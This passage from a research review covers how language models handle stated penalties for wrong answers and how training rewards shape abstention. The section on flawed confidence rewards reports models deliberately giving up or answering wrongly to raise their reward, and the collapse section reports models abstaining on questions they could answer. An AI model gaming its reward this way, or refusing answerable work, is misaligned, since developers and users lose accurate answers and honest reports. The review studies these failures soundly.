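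The phrase search and the language-model grader can disagree widely. Under Moon's original wording, the grader counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, but over a third of these had no abstention phrase in the first sentence. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the phrase search found almost no abstentions. With the "I abstain" line, the two methods disagreed on less than 1% of replies on average, because the models stated their abstentions explicitly.

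Moon checked both methods by labelling replies without knowing which model had produced them. On 240 random replies, the language-model grader agreed with the final labels 97% of the time and the phrase search 84%. A developer whose software acts only on explicit abstentions may still prefer the phrase search.

Length limits can also make a model look cautious. When Moon tested an intermediate version of SmolLM3, 99% of its replies were cut off at the limit of 256 tokens (short pieces of text). The grader counted many of these unfinished replies as abstentions, so the model scored +0.16 at a threshold of 75%, better than any of the 12 main versions. But its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold, and Moon saw no effect from supplying the probability.

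### Why studies disagree about stated penalties

Tests of larger models have found both weaker and stronger responses to the penalty than Kalai and colleagues did. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The prompt stated the points for correct answers, abstentions and errors, with error penalties of up to 100. It did not state the confidence level above which a model should answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

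The models also stated their confidence, and Wang and colleagues calculated how they would have scored if an outside program had withheld answers below the right confidence threshold. At penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. However, all ten scores remained below zero, so the models would have done better by always abstaining. GPT-5-nano's improved score was almost exactly zero, as one would expect if the program had withheld nearly all its answers. For these questions, the gain is evidence that the models answered too often, but not that their stated confidence could be used to identify which answers to keep.

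Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a much clearer response. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to seek advice instead. They told the model to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down, and to choose the fifth option if the estimate was below a stated threshold. As the threshold rose from 0% to 100%, GPT-4o abstained more, and the answers it gave became more accurate.

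GPT-4o still didn't apply the threshold exactly. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to its decisions and estimated that, when it was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 46%. If it had followed the rule, it would have answered at any threshold below 80%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%, although a random choice among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

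Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention. In the open model Gemma 3 27B, they identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Strengthening the high-confidence pattern reduced abstention to 7%, while shifting the activity in the opposite direction raised it to 66.5%. This is good evidence that a model can use its internal confidence to decide whether to answer. A model could do this and still use the same confidence cut-off whatever the stated penalty, so the result is compatible with the finding that models ignore stated penalties.

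Moon also discusses *I-CALM*, a 2026 paper by Zong, Li and colleagues, which found that the reward for abstaining affected models' decisions far more than the penalty for errors. This seems to conflict with Moon's result, since Moon's rule gives more credit for abstaining as the threshold rises. To reconcile the two, Moon suggests that models may respond to whether abstaining earns a reward but much less to its size.

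| Study | Models | Task and instruction | Response to a higher threshold or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models | Short answers, with the threshold and credit stated | More abstention, with one exception |
| Moon | Open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters | Short answers, mostly with the same rule | Little change, or slightly less abstention |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten models of various sizes | Exam and mathematics questions, with only the points stated | Almost no change |
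| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models | Multiple choice, with instructions to estimate confidence and compare it with the threshold | Clearly more abstention |

None of the four studies found models that applied the stated threshold accurately, and their results differ on whether the threshold has much effect at all. Model size can explain only part of this difference. Frontier models abstained more at a 90% threshold than at 75% in most cases, while Moon found no detectable increase in four small models under the same rule on similar questions. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same family when Moon supplied the probability. But Wang and colleagues found that several commercial models responded little to the threshold, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily adjust to a penalty.

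The evidence that wording matters is stronger, because Kumaran and colleagues changed the wording while keeping the model and questions the same. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases and used one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold under a suitable prompt, but doesn't establish that it will under an ordinary one. The prompt from Wang and colleagues may have discouraged abstention, since it asked for the model's "best answer" while offering the option to abstain.

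The task probably matters too. Choosing a numbered option makes abstaining as easy as answering, and asking the model to estimate a probability before it chooses breaks the decision into steps. Moon cites work by Wu and colleagues in which models made better choices when the prompt separated the decision this way. But the four studies differ in models, wording and task, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes. Researchers could find out by running the multiple-choice prompt and the short-answer prompt on the same models and questions.

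The models in these studies are also no longer the newest. Gemini 4 Carbon gives few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, but that test uses only one scoring rule, so the result doesn't show whether the model would change its behaviour under another.

### Whether to state the penalty

Telling the model the penalty is fairer than hiding it. A model that does badly under a hidden penalty may have estimated its chances correctly but answered as if errors mattered less. Stating the penalty removes this ambiguity, and the tester no longer has to decide how cautious a model should be by default. The tester can also use the same questions to measure knowledge, with a penalty of zero, and caution, with higher penalties.

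The main argument for closed rubrics is that they resemble ordinary use. A technician who asks a chatbot for an elevator's weight limit is unlikely to add that it should answer only if it is 99% sure. A model that follows every stated threshold could still guess the limit, because the technician didn't mention the danger of a mistake. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed tests with penalties suited to each question could measure how well models judge the seriousness of an error, though the harms are difficult to assess.

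Results from open rubrics also depend on phrasing. If two versions of the same rule lead to abstention rates of 35% and 10%, a score based on one of them partly measures how the model reacts to particular words. Developers could also train a model to respond to the exact sentence in a well-known test, which would improve its score without making it more careful elsewhere. Testers can reduce both problems by using several wordings and keeping some private.

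The two formats measure different things, so a tester has good reason to use both, and the closed version adds only one run. If a model adjusts well to stated penalties but guesses when the prompt doesn't mention them, its developer needs to improve its default behaviour. If it doesn't adjust even when the penalty is stated, making that penalty stricter in the prompt is unlikely to help.

### What to report

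A report on whether a model follows a stated penalty should include:

1. The full prompt, including any line that names a way to abstain, and the results for at least one other wording of the same rule.
2. The numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions at a penalty of zero and at two or more higher penalties.
3. The score at each penalty for a system that always abstains, and for the same model when it has to answer everything.
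4. The abstention rate when the prompt names a way to abstain but states no threshold, which separates the effect of the wording from that of the rule.
5. The share of questions that the model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one.
6. The accuracy of the answers it chose to give, compared with the accuracy of an equal number chosen by a confidence score.
7. The definition of an abstention, the treatment of unfinished replies, and the grader's agreement with people on a sample of replies.
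8. For an external threshold, the source and number of the labelled questions used to set it, and its results on a different set of questions.

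## Training language models on scores that credit abstention

A model that still guesses when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers may have learned to guess in training, where guessing raised its score. Changing the training score is therefore a more direct test of whether binary grading makes models guess than changing the prompt. If it does, a model trained on a score that credits abstention should guess less than an otherwise identical model trained on binary grading.

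Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several replies to a question, and a program scores each one. Training then makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

### Rewarding "I don't know" above a wrong answer

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards, both of which give 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gives −1 for an abstention. The three-valued reward gives 0 for an abstention, so its threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being correct.

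Suppose the model writes three wrong answers and one "I don't know" to a question. The binary reward gives all four −1, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-valued reward, the average is −0.75 and the abstention scores 0.75 above it. If the other three answers are correct instead, the average is 0.75 and the abstention scores 0.75 below it. The three-valued reward therefore encourages abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on questions the model usually gets right.

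The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, without search results to help. The last column is the remainder.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Binary training eliminated abstention. Compared with three-valued training, it raised the share of correct answers by 4.1 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 40.9 points. When the model could read retrieved documents, the three-valued reward still reduced the share of wrong answers from 39.5% to 19.4%, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower.

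Terven and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in an early phase of their work, which used three models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets. Training with an error penalty beat training with a binary reward in all six comparisons when both were scored with the penalty. But only one of the six penalty-trained results was better than always abstaining.

The size of the credit matters too. In the TruthRL experiments, Wei and colleagues also trained the model with an abstention reward of −0.5 or 0.5, which moves the threshold to 25% or 75%. The last column is calculated from their figures for CRAG with retrieved documents.

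| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Wrong | Unanswered | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they evaluate the models with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which matches that reward. With a penalty of 3, the model trained for a 75% confidence threshold scores highest.

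### One model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each of several penalties. They used Qwen3.5-4B on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives three of the five versions, with net scores calculated from the shares of correct and wrong answers.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 10 |
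|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Among these three, the model trained for each penalty scored best at that penalty. Across all five versions, this was true for only three of the five penalties.

The effect was clearer on logic puzzles about who is lying. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered about 15% of them wrongly after training without a penalty for wrong answers, and under 2% after training with a penalty of 1. The model trained with the penalty also abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones, so it was not just abstaining at random.

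A developer with several such models can ask the most cautious one first and pass the question to the next whenever a model abstains. On MATH, this chain got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. It also got about 10% wrong, because the last model in the chain was trained without a penalty. Without that model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the penalty-1 model alone.

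### Why one model struggles to learn several thresholds

A single model that adjusted to any requested penalty would be more convenient than separate models for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on MATH by picking a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the single model. The changing penalty seems to have acted mostly as noise around that average.

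If a model ignores the stated threshold t, two rewards that set the same threshold can favour different cut-offs. One reward gives 1 for a correct answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The other gives 1 − t, −t and 0, so an answer with probability p of being correct is worth p − t. Suppose training mixes thresholds of 50% and 90% equally. Under the first reward, the penalties are 1 and 9, which average 5, so a model that can't tell the two cases apart should answer when it is more than 83% sure. Under the second, answering is worth p − 0.7 on average, so the cut-off is 70%.

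The gap becomes extreme when every threshold from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The average of t/(1 − t) is then infinite, so under the first reward a model that ignores the threshold should never answer, while under the second it should answer when it is more than 50% confident. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with the first reward and thresholds drawn this way. The model's decisions hardly depended on the threshold, and it abstained too often even at 0%. They attribute this to noisy training, but the infinite average may have contributed.

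Terven and colleagues point out that the second reward also has a weakness. A correct answer earns exactly 1 point more than a wrong one at every threshold t. If all the replies in a group are answers, subtracting the group's average removes t, so the model can learn when to abstain only from groups that include at least one abstention.

In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions, with prompts that stated thresholds of 60%, 75% or 90%, then tested them at 65% and 85%. One version's reward used the threshold stated in the prompt, while the control's always used 75%. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by 2.0 points in the first version and 2.2 in the control. Matching the reward to the prompt therefore gave no visible extra control over abstention, and the difference between the versions' scores was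 too uncertain to establish a benefit.

Some training methods can also erase the effect of a penalty's size, because they divide each reply's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, a penalty of 9 puts the wrong answer 7.9 points below the average. The standard deviation is 2.98, so the result is −2.65. With a penalty of 1, both figures are nine times smaller, so the result is the same. If the one answer is correct instead, it gets +2.65. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once a model rarely answers, this division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1. A penalty of 9, which should set the threshold for answering at 90% confidence, then sets it at 50%.

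### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can train a model to state its confidence and then apply a threshold outside the model, which avoids having to teach it several thresholds. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. Answering accurately and stating confidence honestly therefore both raise the expected reward. Wu and colleagues use the same reward.

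If the Brier penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness, the model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. For example, if the designer subtracts twice the Brier score, an honest answer earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns zero, which is better. Damani and colleagues warn that adding a log score to the reward for correctness has a similar flaw, because the log score's losses have no limit.

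In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked whether models exploit this loophole. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on several sets of questions, including one from which they had removed some of the source texts needed to answer the questions. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | Honest answering beats giving up above | Missing-source questions, easy | Missing-source questions, hard | DeepMath, easy |
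|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0% | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0% | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 50% | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 65% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Brier score only | Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Models trained with the flawed rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the missing-source questions, accuracy fell proportionally more on the hard ones, where giving up was most advantageous. But models don't always learn to give up under such rewards. On another set of maths problems, accuracy on the hard problems was 32% both when the reward subtracted twice the Brier score and when it counted only correctness.

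Wu and colleagues' random thresholds had failed, but their balanced reward worked. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, Qwen3-4B reached 36% accuracy when trained for correctness alone and 40% when trained with the balanced reward. If a program withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50%, their figures imply that the net score per 100 questions would be −25 for the model trained for correctness alone and +18 for the one trained with the balanced reward.

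Training a model to decide whether to answer can work better than training it to report confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues found that whenever errors on MATH were penalized, their models trained with a single penalty scored higher than a model trained to report confidence, especially at high penalties. A developer who knows the penalty in advance may gain by training for it.

### Collapse into always abstaining

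Training with a penalty for wrong answers can also make a model abstain too much. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, and the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. The model should answer only the first half, where it earns 0.45 points per answer on average. Each answer to the other half loses 3.4 points on average, so a model that answers everything loses about 1.5 points per question. Che and colleagues simulated this case, and the model ended up answering nothing.

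This happens because the model's general tendency to answer affects all questions at once. Early losses on hard questions lower this tendency, so the model also answers fewer easy ones. The tendency is hard to raise again because the strength of the training signal is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the model answers. The signal is about 250 times weaker at P = 0.1% than at P = 50%, since a model that almost never answers is almost never rewarded for answering.

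Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that the pull from the usual form of this term weakens by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

The same collapse occurred in Qwen2.5-1.5B when it was trained on a mixture of questions on which answering everything lost points. Within ten training steps, the median chance of answering fell from 100% to under 1% on 500 questions the model could answer. When forced to answer these questions, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run with the reward signal removed from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000.

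In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments on logic puzzles, with a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles reached 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

A developer can estimate the danger beforehand by comparing the model's starting accuracy with the threshold. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model that began with 70% accuracy on grade-school maths, so answering every question scored better on average than abstaining until the penalty for a wrong answer reached 2.34. Below that penalty, the model kept answering. In some other experiments, models kept giving riskier replies slightly past the break-even point because training had made those replies more accurate.

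Models also don't always collapse into abstaining on every question when answering loses points on average. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided this collapse partly because answering everything may have gained points on average on its training questions. Yet on the CRAG test without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B got more answers wrong than right before training, and it still answered about a third of the questions after training. These results come from test questions, so they don't establish whether answering gained points during training, but they suggest that collapse also depends on details of the method.

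Researchers have tried three remedies:

1. Che and colleagues made the model answer every question in training and rewarded accuracy and honest confidence, leaving abstention to a later threshold. Coverage in the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the result doesn't show that a confidence stated in words would work as well.
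2. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and penalized abstaining on the answerable ones. Without this penalty the model refused far too many of them. A penalty of 1 restored accuracy better than one of 0.5, and the model still handled unanswerable questions well.
3. Bottman and Oblomkov first made the riskier reply pay generously, then cut the payment once the model had improved. In three runs on logic problems, the model still gave the riskier, honest reply at least 67% of the time. The same model trained on the lower payment from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. In these problems the safe reply was an unproved claim, so the method still needs a test on abstention.

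### Learning which questions look hard

A model can also abstain selectively without judging its own knowledge. If questions about obscure villages are difficult for everybody, the model may learn to decline any question that mentions such a village, including the few it could answer.

Moon tested for this by *fine-tuning* OLMo 3 7B, which means training it to imitate chosen replies, without a reward. The training set had 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Moon trained the model to answer if its recalibrated P(True) was above a stated threshold of 50% or 90%, and to say "I don't know" otherwise. A later version used four thresholds.

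| Stated threshold | Coverage, trained at 50% and 90% | Coverage, trained at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% |

The first version answered fewer questions at the 30% threshold than at 50%, the reverse of what the rule requires. Its training hadn't included the 30% threshold. The second version, trained with more thresholds, got the order right and scored higher than always abstaining at 40% and 60%, two thresholds not included in its training. At 75%, neither version clearly scored higher than always abstaining. The second version also had 50% more training examples and only one run, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone.

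To find out what OLMo 3 had learned, Moon trained a copy on decisions based on another model's confidence. The copy chose which questions to answer about as well as the original did, and so did a rule based only on how often other models got each question right. Moon therefore concludes that OLMo 3 had learned how difficult questions are in general, not which ones it could answer itself. In the same test, Qwen2.5-7B's own confidence was a more useful guide than another model's, and the model scored above zero at the unseen 75% threshold, although Moon ran this only once.

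The abstentions also depended on the prompt's wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, the first version's coverage at 75% rose from 1% to more than 93%. The second version failed in the same way. A developer who tested only the original prompt would have missed both failures.

### Whether abstention carries over to new subjects

Imitation also transferred badly in the TruthRL experiments. As a comparison, Wei and colleagues trained a model to reply "I don't know" to CRAG questions that it had failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this model abstained on 91.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% before training to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

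Wu and colleagues trained their model's confidence only on maths, and the training carried over partially to the factual questions in SimpleQA. The model knew just 6% of the answers, but its Brier score improved from 0.76 to 0.34. They call calibration a transferable skill, though their figures also imply that the net score with a 50% threshold rose only from about −80 to −40. The model was still at least 50% confident in a wrong answer on over 40% of the questions.

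Terven and colleagues trained a separate *selector* to predict whether a model's answers were right, without changing the model itself. They compared the selector with the model's own P(True), recalibrated on TriviaQA. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector did better than P(True) on average, but 43% of the answers it released were wrong. It scored −0.012, slightly less than always abstaining would score. The grader required a match with a listed answer and rejected some valid answers. Correcting a sample of these grades raised the score to −0.004.

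### How far training bears out the incentive claim

Naboulsi argued that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show whether rewards cause models to invent citations. The TruthRL comparison is such an experiment for short factual answers. With the same model, questions and training method, changing the reward raised abstention from 0% to 45%. Mohamadi and colleagues found the same effect in logic and mathematics. This is strong evidence that rewarding only correctness can teach a model to guess, and that crediting abstention can reverse much of the effect.

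These experiments are weaker evidence about why commercial chatbots guess. The main results come from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and none of the experiments examined how developers choose rewards.

At a threshold of 75%, OLMo 3 declined many questions that it should have answered, so a score that rewards good judgement about when to answer doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. A developer who trains with such a score should track coverage as well as the average score, force answers to some of the declined questions to measure how often the model can answer them correctly, and repeat the test with new wording and new subjects.
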